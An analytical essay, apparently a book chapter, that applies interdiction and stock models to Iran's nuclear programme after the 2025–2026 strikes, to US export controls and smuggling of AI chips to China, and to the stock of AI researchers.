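tⱼ ≥ tᵢ + nᵢ − yᵢ + zᵢxᵢ, whenever task j must wait for task i to finish

cost of the chosen tasks + cost of speeding them up ≤ B

The first limit keeps the interdictor within its budget V, where vᵢ is the cost of delaying task i. The second prevents task j from starting until task i has run for its normal length nᵢ, minus any time saved, plus a delay zᵢ if the interdictor chose to delay that task. The third keeps the proliferator within its budget B.

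There are about 65 million ways to choose four of 200 tasks, so checking every plan would take too long. Brown and colleagues instead have a computer alternate between the two sides. It finds the proliferator's best reply to one interdiction plan, adds that reply to a list, and looks for a new plan that does well against the whole list. Each reply shows how much delay that plan guarantees, and each new plan gives an upper limit on the delay any plan could achieve. The search stops when the two figures are close enough.

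For simplicity, the model assumes that every interdiction adds a fixed delay and happens before the project begins. A real interdictor could save some effort for later, so Brown and colleagues consider their result a cautious estimate of the achievable delay. They also describe an extension in which a strike undoes a finished task, such as building a plant.

### The published case study

The case study describes an imaginary medium-sized developing country with about 200 tasks to complete and three possible enrichment routes. The costs are fictitious, and the interdictor uses only mild, non-military measures. Without interference, the country has a small first batch of weapons after 260 weeks, or five years. The table gives the results when the country has $380 million to spend, with a range where the computer stopped before finding the exact answer.

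| Interdictions allowed | Weeks to completion | Delay in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 0 |
| 1 | 316 | 56 |
| 2 | 350 | 90 |
| 3 | 352 to 374 | 92 to 114 |
| 4 | 368 to 387 | 108 to 127 |

The first interdiction delays the project by more than a year, and the second adds about eight months. The third and fourth together add only about four to eight months. An extra $100 million lets the proliferator recover about ten of the 90 weeks it loses to two interdictions.

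At full speed, the three routes take between 192 and 196 weeks to produce the material. Closing the two fastest would therefore delay a well-funded proliferator by only about four weeks. The best plans always include a step that all three routes share in some form, so the proliferator can't avoid the delay by switching routes.

This result depends on the generous assumption that the interdictor will have discovered the proliferator's route before having to act. Brown and colleagues use this assumption to justify how the model counts interdictions. When the model allows one interdiction, the interdictor may pick a task on each of the three routes, but only the task on the route the proliferator chooses counts toward the limit. An interdictor that hasn't discovered the route may need to interfere with all three.

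Secrecy matters much less here than in the four-task example. With two interdictions, the project takes 356 weeks if the proliferator never notices them and 348 if it sees them and replans. In *How to Optimally Interdict a Belligerent Project to Develop a Nuclear Weapon*, Skroch (2004) used an earlier version of the model and found a larger gap, 340 weeks compared with 324. In both versions, most of the delay remains even when the proliferator knows exactly what the interdictor has done.

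Buying the enriched uranium would save the country only a year, because much of the other work happens during enrichment. Two interdictions would then delay the project by 36 weeks. In nearly all these cases the country still gets its weapon. In the model, interference can stop the project permanently only by making it cost more than the country can afford.

### When a rival waits, strikes or bargains

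In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe examine what a government knows about another state's nuclear project and when it should go to war over it. Brown and colleagues take that knowledge for granted and do not address when to go to war. In Bas and Coe's model, a programme has two stages. In each period, a first-stage programme has a chance ε of reaching the second stage, and a second-stage programme has a chance λ of producing a weapon. The observing state sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached, but often learns nothing.

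A weapon would let its owner demand larger concessions. If that loss outweighs the cost of war, the observer attacks as soon as it learns that the programme is in the second stage. Reliable news that the programme is still in the first stage lets it relax. While no news arrives, its suspicion grows. After i periods without news, the probability that the programme has reached the second stage is

εA/(1 + εA), where A = α + α² + … + αⁱ and α = (1 − λ)/(1 − ε).

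If ε is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, this probability is 18 per cent after one period, 52 per cent after four and 80 per cent after ten. If λ is 0.4, it never exceeds 37.5 per cent. This is because a programme that had been in the second stage for long would probably have produced a weapon by now, and Bas and Coe assume that everyone would know about it.

Eventually the observer may attack on suspicion alone. This resembles the trigger level for strikes on Al Qaeda, except that the trigger here is the observer's belief about the programme rather than the programme's actual size. The observer waits longer if war is expensive and attacks sooner if the weapon would shift power sharply. Because it acts on an estimate, it may start a "mistaken" war against a programme that is still in the first stage.

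Delaying a programme can therefore make a weapon more likely. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, no news ever arrives, and the observer attacks after four periods, when its suspicion reaches 52 per cent. The chance that the weapon arrives first is about 15 per cent. If sabotage halves ε to 0.1 and the observer still attacks after four periods, that chance falls to 8 per cent. But if the observer waits until its suspicion reaches 52 per cent, it waits 11 periods, and the chance rises to 34 per cent. In the full model the observer recalculates how much suspicion it will tolerate, but Bas and Coe still find that small slowdowns make a weapon less likely, while large ones often make the observer so patient that a weapon becomes more likely.

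Better monitoring makes mistaken wars rarer, but it has a similar drawback. The observer restarts its wait after each report that a programme is still in its first stage. If monitoring was poor and the observer had little patience, an improvement can give the programme enough extra time to succeed.

The historical evidence loosely fits the central claim. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe found preventive attacks in about 6 per cent of cases in which intelligence estimates put success less than four years away, and in 1.9 per cent of the others. States were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near. But the data contain only 219 cases, so these percentages represent at most about 13 attacks. Most programmes that seemed close to success were never attacked.

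The 2016 model assumes that the two states can't make a deal. In a follow-up, Bas and Coe conclude that deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to offer the proliferator more, and the threat of immediate attack enforces it. A proliferator that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one and keep working on the weapon.

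### What sabotage and strikes destroyed in Iran

Iran's nuclear programme suffered years of sabotage before it was bombed. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, is thought to have wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at the Natanz plant. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. In April 2021, an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran responded days later by announcing that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, far closer than before to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons.

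Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* reviews the programme step by step.

| Part of the programme | Damage | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Many of about 18,000 operating machines probably destroyed | Nearly 4,000 that were not running, and possibly others at unknown sites |
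| Plants for processing uranium | Main plants destroyed | Existing supplies, and the ability to rebuild |
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | Little; most of about 440 kg is probably trapped underground at Isfahan | Enough for nine or ten weapons after further enrichment |
| Expertise | An estimated 11 to 20 scientists killed | Probably many other trained scientists |

These heavy losses may matter less than they would for an ordinary stock, because several of the destroyed plants carry out early steps that Iran would need to repeat only if it started again from ore. The surviving uranium has already gone through those steps and most of the enrichment. If Iran can reach it, the shortest path to a first weapon bypasses much of the damage, just as the state in the four-task example bypassed the delay to method A.

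### Months or years

Official estimates of the delay have differed widely. A leaked preliminary assessment by the American Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July 2025 that it was one to two years. The White House has maintained that the strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. In May 2026, The Straits Times reported in *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* that American intelligence agencies had estimated before the strikes that Iran needed three to six months to build a weapon, and afterwards raised the estimate to nine months to a year. By those estimates, the strikes added between three and nine months.

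Outside specialists are also cautious about claims of destruction. *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026), a report on the Israeli news site Ynet, cites experts who believed in August 2026 that Iran could still produce a bomb in less than a year. Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear specialist interviewed in Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026), considers the delay significant but thinks Iran still has the resources to rebuild.

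Some of these claims are compatible, since rebuilding an entire enrichment industry could take years even if the shortest path to one weapon takes months. An estimate of the shortest path also depends on whether Iran can recover the buried uranium without being stopped. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that American agencies watch the Isfahan site and are confident they could detect an attempt to recover the uranium and respond.

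The second round of bombing supports this explanation. A new war began on 28 February 2026, and two months later the intelligence estimate was still nine months to a year. American attacks had focused on conventional forces, and analysts suggested that few major nuclear targets were left that could be destroyed easily and safely. i24NEWS's *Iran's nuclear timeline remains one year despite US-Israeli air campaign* reports that the estimate will probably stay the same unless someone seizes or destroys the enriched uranium.

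The estimate also didn't shrink as the months passed, because it measures how long the remaining work would take once Iran committed itself to building a weapon. Both models assume that a proliferator always keeps working towards a weapon. But Iran, which denies wanting one, may have chosen to stop short of building one, in which case the delay matters only if Iran changes its mind.

Bombing can make such a change more likely, much as attacking a terrorist group can provoke people to join it. In November 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the country's nuclear doctrine had not changed "for now", according to JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile*. Iranian officials had long cited Ali Khamenei's religious ruling against weapons of mass destruction. Khamenei, the supreme leader, was killed in the opening strike of the 2026 war.

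### Less information after the strikes

The strikes also deprived outside governments of much of their information about Iran's nuclear program. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026, in which the agency said it still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether the plant held nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* adds that the agency can't rule out that Iran has diverted material from peaceful use, though this is not evidence that Iran has done so.

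In Bas and Coe's model, losing inspectors makes a mistaken war more likely, because the observer gets fewer of the reassuring reports that would lead it to wait. The destruction of Iran's air defences also makes such a war more likely. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, has argued that it reduces the nuclear threat by leaving the remaining sites exposed, i24NEWS reports. But it also means that an attacker would lose less in another attack, and the model's observer attacks sooner when it expects to lose less in a war.

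Iran has also changed its plans. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says it built underground sites because of the threat of American and Israeli attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports alarm about one site, Pickaxe Mountain, which President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. Moving work underground takes time and money, but it makes the next interdiction harder.

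Bas and Coe's model explains the first strikes on Iran, in June 2025, better than what followed. Iran then seemed only months from a weapon, which is when the model predicts an attack. But in the model, war ends the contest. In their historical data, Bas and Coe likewise treat Iraq's programme as restarting from the first stage after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. The 2025 strikes did not return Iran to the first stage, because its enriched uranium survived.

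### Delay and permanent loss

Iran can rebuild a destroyed plant, so the strike only delays it, for a time that depends on money, parts and secrecy. The death of an experienced scientist may do more lasting harm if nobody else has the same practical skills, but enough trained colleagues can limit that loss. Taking the enriched uranium out of the country would deprive Iran of that material permanently. Replacing it would take much longer now that so many of Iran's centrifuges and processing plants are gone. The loss of the uranium and the damage from the strikes would therefore reinforce each other, as delays to A and B did in the example.

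Removing the uranium safely would be very difficult without Iran's cooperation, so a deal may be the quickest way to a longer delay. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes a June 2026 memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Iran could have enriched the diluted uranium again if it had working centrifuges, and the United States could have ended the waivers. This resembles Bas and Coe's late deal, in which the fear of attack makes the proliferator keep its promises.

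That fear works only if the proliferator also believes that keeping its promises will prevent an attack. In Báo Mới's *Iran 'vạch lằn ranh đỏ'*, Araghchi says that fighting resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire and questions the value of an agreement that could collapse within months. By November the memorandum was no longer under negotiation and Iran was refusing to send its uranium abroad. The United States carried out new strikes that month while Trump claimed progress in talks (Euronews, *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks*, 2026).

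There was still no deal on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Iran called its seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz non-negotiable, that the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, and that Trump thought renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government. Nearly 18 months after the first strikes, the IAEA still could not verify where the enriched uranium was.

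## AI chips: export controls, smuggling and falling compute needs

Training an advanced AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. Chips resemble enriched uranium in this respect, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should control them for similar reasons. But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, while the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods. A limit on chips therefore becomes less effective over time, even if nobody evades it.

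The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. The adversary here is a large state with its own chip industry, and the stock is the computing power available to its companies and government. Because chips differ widely in power, analysts often measure the stock in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

### Where China's computing power comes from

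Chinese companies buy foreign chips legally, buy smuggled ones, use chips made in China, and rent computing power in other countries. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of nearly 2 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 9 per cent of the world's. Smuggled chips supplied about a fifth of China's computing power at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

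Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how much AI compute has been smuggled into China. The first takes publicly alleged diversions, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sells, giving about 700,000.

The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both ranges are very wide and the diversion method depends on the assumption that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of the total. Two cases also account for about 90 per cent of the alleged diversions. One involves servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer, and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company against which American prosecutors have announced no charges. If Megaspeed's missing chips never went to China, the alleged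 total falls by about 40 per cent.

*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), an earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips for 2024. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 for that year and 280,000 for 2025. The chips' combined computing power tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents to 480,000, because buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The two estimates are compatible but not independent, since Epoch AI borrowed much of its seller method from CNAS.

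China once bought far more AI chips legally than it made. Epoch AI reports that about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, while Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips. Most of the Nvidia chips were versions the company had weakened to comply with American rules. China spent almost $18 billion on one of these, the H20, and got the computing power of only about 220,000 H100s.

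Figures for Chinese production since then conflict. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article against new controls, says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025, but gives no source. American officials had estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced chips in all of 2025. Both 2025 figures could be right if Huawei was selling from inventory, or if the larger count includes less advanced chips.

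The analyst firm SemiAnalysis calculates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. A die is the bare piece of silicon. A finished accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms have struggled to mass-produce. The figure is therefore an upper limit on die production, not a forecast of finished accelerators.

Rented computing is the hardest to measure, and Epoch AI leaves it out, but a forecast reported in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) gives a rough idea of its scale. The investment bank Jefferies thought new American rules on rented computing might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. At about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the price in the Super Micro case, that would buy 2.5 to 3.5 million units, more than China's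 estimated stock at the end of 2025. The rules also restrict sales to five other countries, so Chinese rentals are probably worth less than the forecast amount, but they could still rival the other sources.

### Hardware failure and obsolescence

AI chips become obsolete quickly. Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. If the installed total grows at the same pace, a stock that stays the same size loses half its share of the world's computing power every nine months. This gives an obsolescence rate, o, of about 0.92 a year.

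Suppose 5 per cent of chips fail each year and the discount rate is also 5 per cent. If harm depends on what a chip can do, the shadow price of one more chip in China is h/(0.05 + 0.05) = 10h. If harm depends on China's share of the world's computing power, the shadow price is h/(0.05 + 0.05 + 0.92), or about 0.98h. A government that fears a particular dangerous use should therefore be willing to pay about ten times as much to stop a chip as one that fears only losing a race.

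American authorities cannot seize smuggled chips inside China, where reselling them is legal. The removal rate e is therefore close to zero, and the controls have to reduce the inflow instead. Rented chips are an exception, because the owner can cut off a customer at any time.

### American controls since 2022

Most of the controls are preventive, since they stop chips from becoming available to Chinese buyers. Interdiction consists mainly of prosecutions and measures that help investigators find diverted chips.

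| Date | Measure | Type |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips | Prevention |
| October 2023 | Commerce tightens and widens the restrictions | Prevention |
| April 2025 | Commerce requires licences for the H20, then lifts the restriction in July | Prevention, later relaxed |
| January 2026 | Commerce begins case-by-case review of H200 exports | Prevention, relaxed |
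| November 2026 | Commerce restricts remote access to chips and requires licences for five more countries | Mostly prevention; interdiction where it ends existing access |
| Under the Trump administration | Prosecutors charge 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations | Interdiction |
| Before Congress in December 2026 | Chip Security Act would require location or inventory checks | Mostly interdiction |
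| Before Congress in December 2026 | AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months | Prevention |
| Before Congress in December 2026 | Match Act would further restrict chipmaking equipment | Prevention |

The H200 is more powerful than the H20, another chip in Nvidia's Hopper family, but by late 2026 it was two generations behind the company's best chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions of sale, including that shipments to China and Macau not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. The United States also collected a 25 per cent tariff.

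Licensing is effective prevention only if officials vet buyers properly. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* reports that a New York Times investigation found no apparent activity at one approved company's listed address.

The Chinese government limited H200 imports more than the American government did. In July 2026, a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 chips each, but Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, leaving about 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping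 licensed Hopper chips to China and gave no reason.

On the measure used here, an H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong nearly match the median estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. But the figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending in October. Divided among 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, compared with about $25,000 for an H100 in several smuggling cases. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sales or the count is too high.

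### Rented computing

The November 2026 rule covers computing power that never enters China. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this equals about 750 H100s. These companies have their headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or about 20 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

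National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre already providing remote access must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. This requirement can take away computing power that Chinese companies already use. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion. Chips for companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters report their shipments. The rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a broader system of country tiers that the government had never enforced.

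The legal basis for controlling rentals is uncertain. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. The department had also supported a bill that would give it the power to control rentals. The House of Representatives has passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act also contains provisions on remote access, so Congress may settle the question before a court does.

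### Prosecutions and location checks

The count of 17 defendants comes from a joint government statement quoted in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested the owner of a Californian company, who is accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). At the Super Micro price, $300 million buys about 17,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 4 per cent of the estimated amount smuggled in 2025. Other investigations continue. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*.

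Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deliveries. The chips already delivered stay in China, so a prosecution helps only by stopping the same people from sending more or by discouraging others. Chip smugglers may be harder to replace than drug dealers if a few large operations handle most of the trade. Alleged diversions are concentrated in two cases, which suggests that they do, but large operations are also more likely to be noticed, so small ones may account for more of the trade than the records show.

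Location checks would let investigators act sooner. The Chip Security Act would allow these checks to be made through inspections, company declarations or signals from the chip itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him in private that the company could track its chips, though he has nothing in writing. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that Nvidia has since announced it will require some cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can track the location of its processors. This makes it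 harder to argue that tracking is technically impossible, although it doesn't show that the software would defeat a determined smuggler.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version of the bill that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. That version lists only "periodic" audits, but Rehman would prefer random or short-notice ones like those used in nuclear inspections. Chips exported before the requirement takes effect might carry no tracking mechanism, but the rapid growth of computing power makes this gap less important. If the world's installed computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made in the first year of the requirement would supply about 60 per cent of the total by the end of that year.

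Eastland reports that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

### How falling compute needs weaken a cap

If a capability takes C units of computing power today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the same capability takes only C/gᵗ after t years. Suppose that controls leave the adversary with a tenth of the computing power it needs. If its stock stays at that level, it has to wait until efficiency has improved tenfold:

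gᵗ = 10, so t = ln 10/ln g.

If the stock also grows by a factor of s each year, the wait falls to ln 10/(ln g + ln s).

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table's values of 6 and 16 fall within that range. Its last column assumes the adversary's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, as fast as worldwide sales of computing power.

| Yearly efficiency gain, g | Delay with a fixed stock | Delay with a growing stock |
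|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |

A tenfold cut would gain two years under the lowest estimate of g and about seven months under the highest. These figures assume that the efficiency gains reach the adversary. If the leading laboratories improve sixfold a year but the adversary can copy or discover only a threefold gain, the delay is 2.1 years instead of 1.3.

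Equal proportional cuts add equal delays, so a hundredfold cut delays the adversary only twice as long as a tenfold cut. Small cuts gain little time. If smuggling supplied a third of China's stock, ending it completely would have left two-thirds, which at g = 3 means a delay of ln 1.5/ln 3 years, or between four and five months. Across Epoch AI's range for smuggling, the delay runs from about two months to about nine. It would be shorter if Chinese companies replaced the lost chips with rented or domestic ones.

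In a race, however, controls can be worthwhile for preserving a lead even when they delay any particular capability by only a year or so. If both sides benefit equally from better methods, a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power still has a tenth after g has risen for years. It reaches every milestone later, and a cap that keeps the ratio constant also keeps its relative disadvantage constant.

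During the 18-month ban in the AI Overwatch Act, worldwide sales of computing power would quadruple, so a shipment of Blackwell chips that arrived at the end would add only a quarter as much to China's share of new capacity as one that arrived at the start. But if g is 3, the later shipment would supply about five times as large a share of the compute needed for a fixed capability. Delaying the sale helps the United States keep its lead, but does not make the chips safe to sell if the concern is one particular dangerous use.

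### Slowing China or building up its industry

The best evidence that controls slow China is the price it pays for computing power. Resellers in China sometimes charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Epoch AI lists one case in which servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. Doubling the price halves the computing power a fixed budget buys, which at g = 3 sets a buyer back about seven and a half months. The legal H20s were expensive too, at about $80,000 per H100-equivalent. That figure exaggerates the burden, because Nvidia reduced the H20's processing speed much more than its memory performance, and memory performance is important for running a finished AI system.

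The price premium shows that export restrictions make chips scarce, but as with cocaine, it does not show that more prosecutions would raise the price further.

The opposing argument is that export controls encourage the development of substitutes. A Townhall article compares them to a 1998 law that placed American communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. In response, foreign manufacturers built a separate supply chain and advertised satellites without American parts. The article argues that controls on AI chips gave Chinese companies the same incentive, and cites Huawei's growth as evidence.

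China's refusal to admit most of the H200s fits this argument. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes the refusal to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies need more computing power. But the refusal also suggests that relaxing the export controls will not win the market back. The controls caused little of the substitution if China would have sought independence anyway, and even if they caused most of it, the change may already be too advanced to reverse by offering older chips.

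The effect can be treated like provoked recruitment. Suppose controls keep out q units of computing power a year but also make China's annual production grow by an extra b units each year. After q/b years, the extra annual production equals the computing power kept out each year. China's total stock is still smaller than it would have been without controls, because of the earlier losses, and it catches up only after 2q/b years. For example, if q were 500,000 and b were 100,000, yearly inflow would recover after five years and the stock after ten.

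Huawei shipped up to 270,000 more chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, a rise of about 540,000 at a yearly rate. If each chip equalled an H100 and controls caused a fifth of the increase, b would be about 100,000. If controls caused all of it, the stock would catch up in less than two years. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much of Huawei's growth would have happened without controls, which shipment figures alone cannot show. A government may reasonably accept a b of 100,000 if it expects the decisive period in AI within three years, but perhaps not if it is planning for 15 years.

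Controls on equipment are meant to reduce b. Chipmaking machines form a second stock, which adds to the stock of chips every year the machines run. The Match Act would further restrict sales of these machines by companies like ASML, a Dutch manufacturer that expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An earlier version would also have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but Eastland reports that the bill now requires only a licence. Refusing service would raise the decay rate of China's factories, giving the United States some influence over capacity that China already has.

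Chip controls and equipment controls strengthen each other, unlike prevention and removal in the basic model. A chip ban that encourages domestic production makes restricting chipmaking equipment more worthwhile.

Opponents also warn that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research. This was not an immediate problem in November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the rule on rented computing would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for Nvidia's chips. The argument would be stronger if demand elsewhere weakened. China has also promised unspecified countermeasures, and Nvidia's sales do not measure the harm these could do.

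### States and criminal groups

Hendrycks and colleagues propose different policies for rival states and for "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states). Their compute-security proposals concern mainly the rogue actors. Governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories of high-end chips, add location features to the chips, tell allies about suspicious deliveries, and verify that owners take obsolete chips out of use, since these still work.

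"Superintelligence Strategy" relies on deterrence against rival states. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tries to gain sole control of the most powerful AI should expect rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. The target is a project, as in the nuclear models, but the threat is meant to make the attack unnecessary. The paper proposes supply restrictions against rogue actors, whereas American chip controls use them against a rival state.

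The argument about domestic substitutes hardly applies to a criminal group, which cannot build a chip industry in response to export controls. Such a group needs only enough computing power for a particular purpose, not enough to match the leading laboratories, and falling requirements eventually bring that amount within reach. Barnett writes that training a leading system may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If a group has only ten, efficiency must improve at least a thousandfold before it can train a system as capable in the same time. This would take 6.3 years if efficiency triples each year (g = 3) and 1.7 years if it improves sixtyfold each year (g = 60).

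Running a finished model is much easier than training one, and may take only a few chips. A group that obtains an existing model can skip training, so controls on large numbers of chips offer little protection once such a model is available. The United States has begun to restrict models as well, including through a June 2026 directive described in *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

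Policies designed for states can miss small groups. The November 2026 rule, for example, applies only to companies from listed countries that use more than about 750 H100s, so it does not cover a criminal group based elsewhere or one that rents 50. Its threshold will also need to fall if the rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from training systems of a given ability. A system that takes 100,000 H100s today would need only 750 after about four and a half years at g = 3, or after 14 months at g = 60.

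### Whether the time for control is running out

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. Barnett is concerned about dangerous AI development anywhere, including in the countries that now impose export controls. Barnett considers an international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of computing power, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chip production, and restrict research that makes the limit less effective. Inspectors would verify compliance.

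Such an agreement may be easier now than later because a handful of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the chips, measured by performance. Barnett expects tracking new production to be much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they may leave no formal records. Countries that expect a ban may also stockpile chips beforehand, so announcing planned controls could increase the hidden stock.

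Barnett also ranks the dangers by how easily governments could reverse them. Governments could in principle correct a failure of chip monitoring, but recovering chips from many hidden sites would be difficult. Undoing progress in training methods would be almost impossible, because researchers would still know the published techniques. Efficiency gains also make hidden chips more dangerous, since a collection too small to matter today may matter in a few years.

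The resulting "point of no return" resembles the tipping threshold in the drug models, except that the analyst could calculate that threshold from assumed costs and growth rates. Barnett accepts that nobody may know when AI has reached its threshold, and concludes that governments should act early. But some early measures can bring the threshold closer, so uncertainty alone does not justify all of them. For example, if sales bans lead China to build a separate chip industry, they make the world's chip production less concentrated, and Barnett's agreement depends on production staying concentrated.

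Location checks carry less of this risk than sales bans because they leave most customers free to buy. They would also produce the inventory that a later agreement would need. Townhall argues that even tracking could drive customers to other suppliers. Nvidia's new tracking requirement for foreign cloud companies will test that claim, since those companies must now either accept the software or buy chips elsewhere.

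## AI researchers and know-how

Unlike chips, AI researchers can train more researchers, and they can resign and move abroad. A country adds to its stock of researchers by educating and hiring people, and loses some each year to retirement, other professions and other countries. Because existing researchers teach new ones, the inflow depends on the stock, as it does when members of a militant group recruit their friends.

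Suppose each researcher trains g others a year who would not otherwise have learned the work. The shadow price of one more researcher in a rival country is then

L = h/(r + d − g).

If r and d are both 5 per cent, a researcher who teaches nobody has a shadow price of 10h, the same as a chip that loses no value through obsolescence. If each researcher trains one extra person every 25 years (g = 0.04), the price rises to 16.7h. The formula fails once g reaches r + d, but teaching cannot continue at that rate forever because students and jobs run out.

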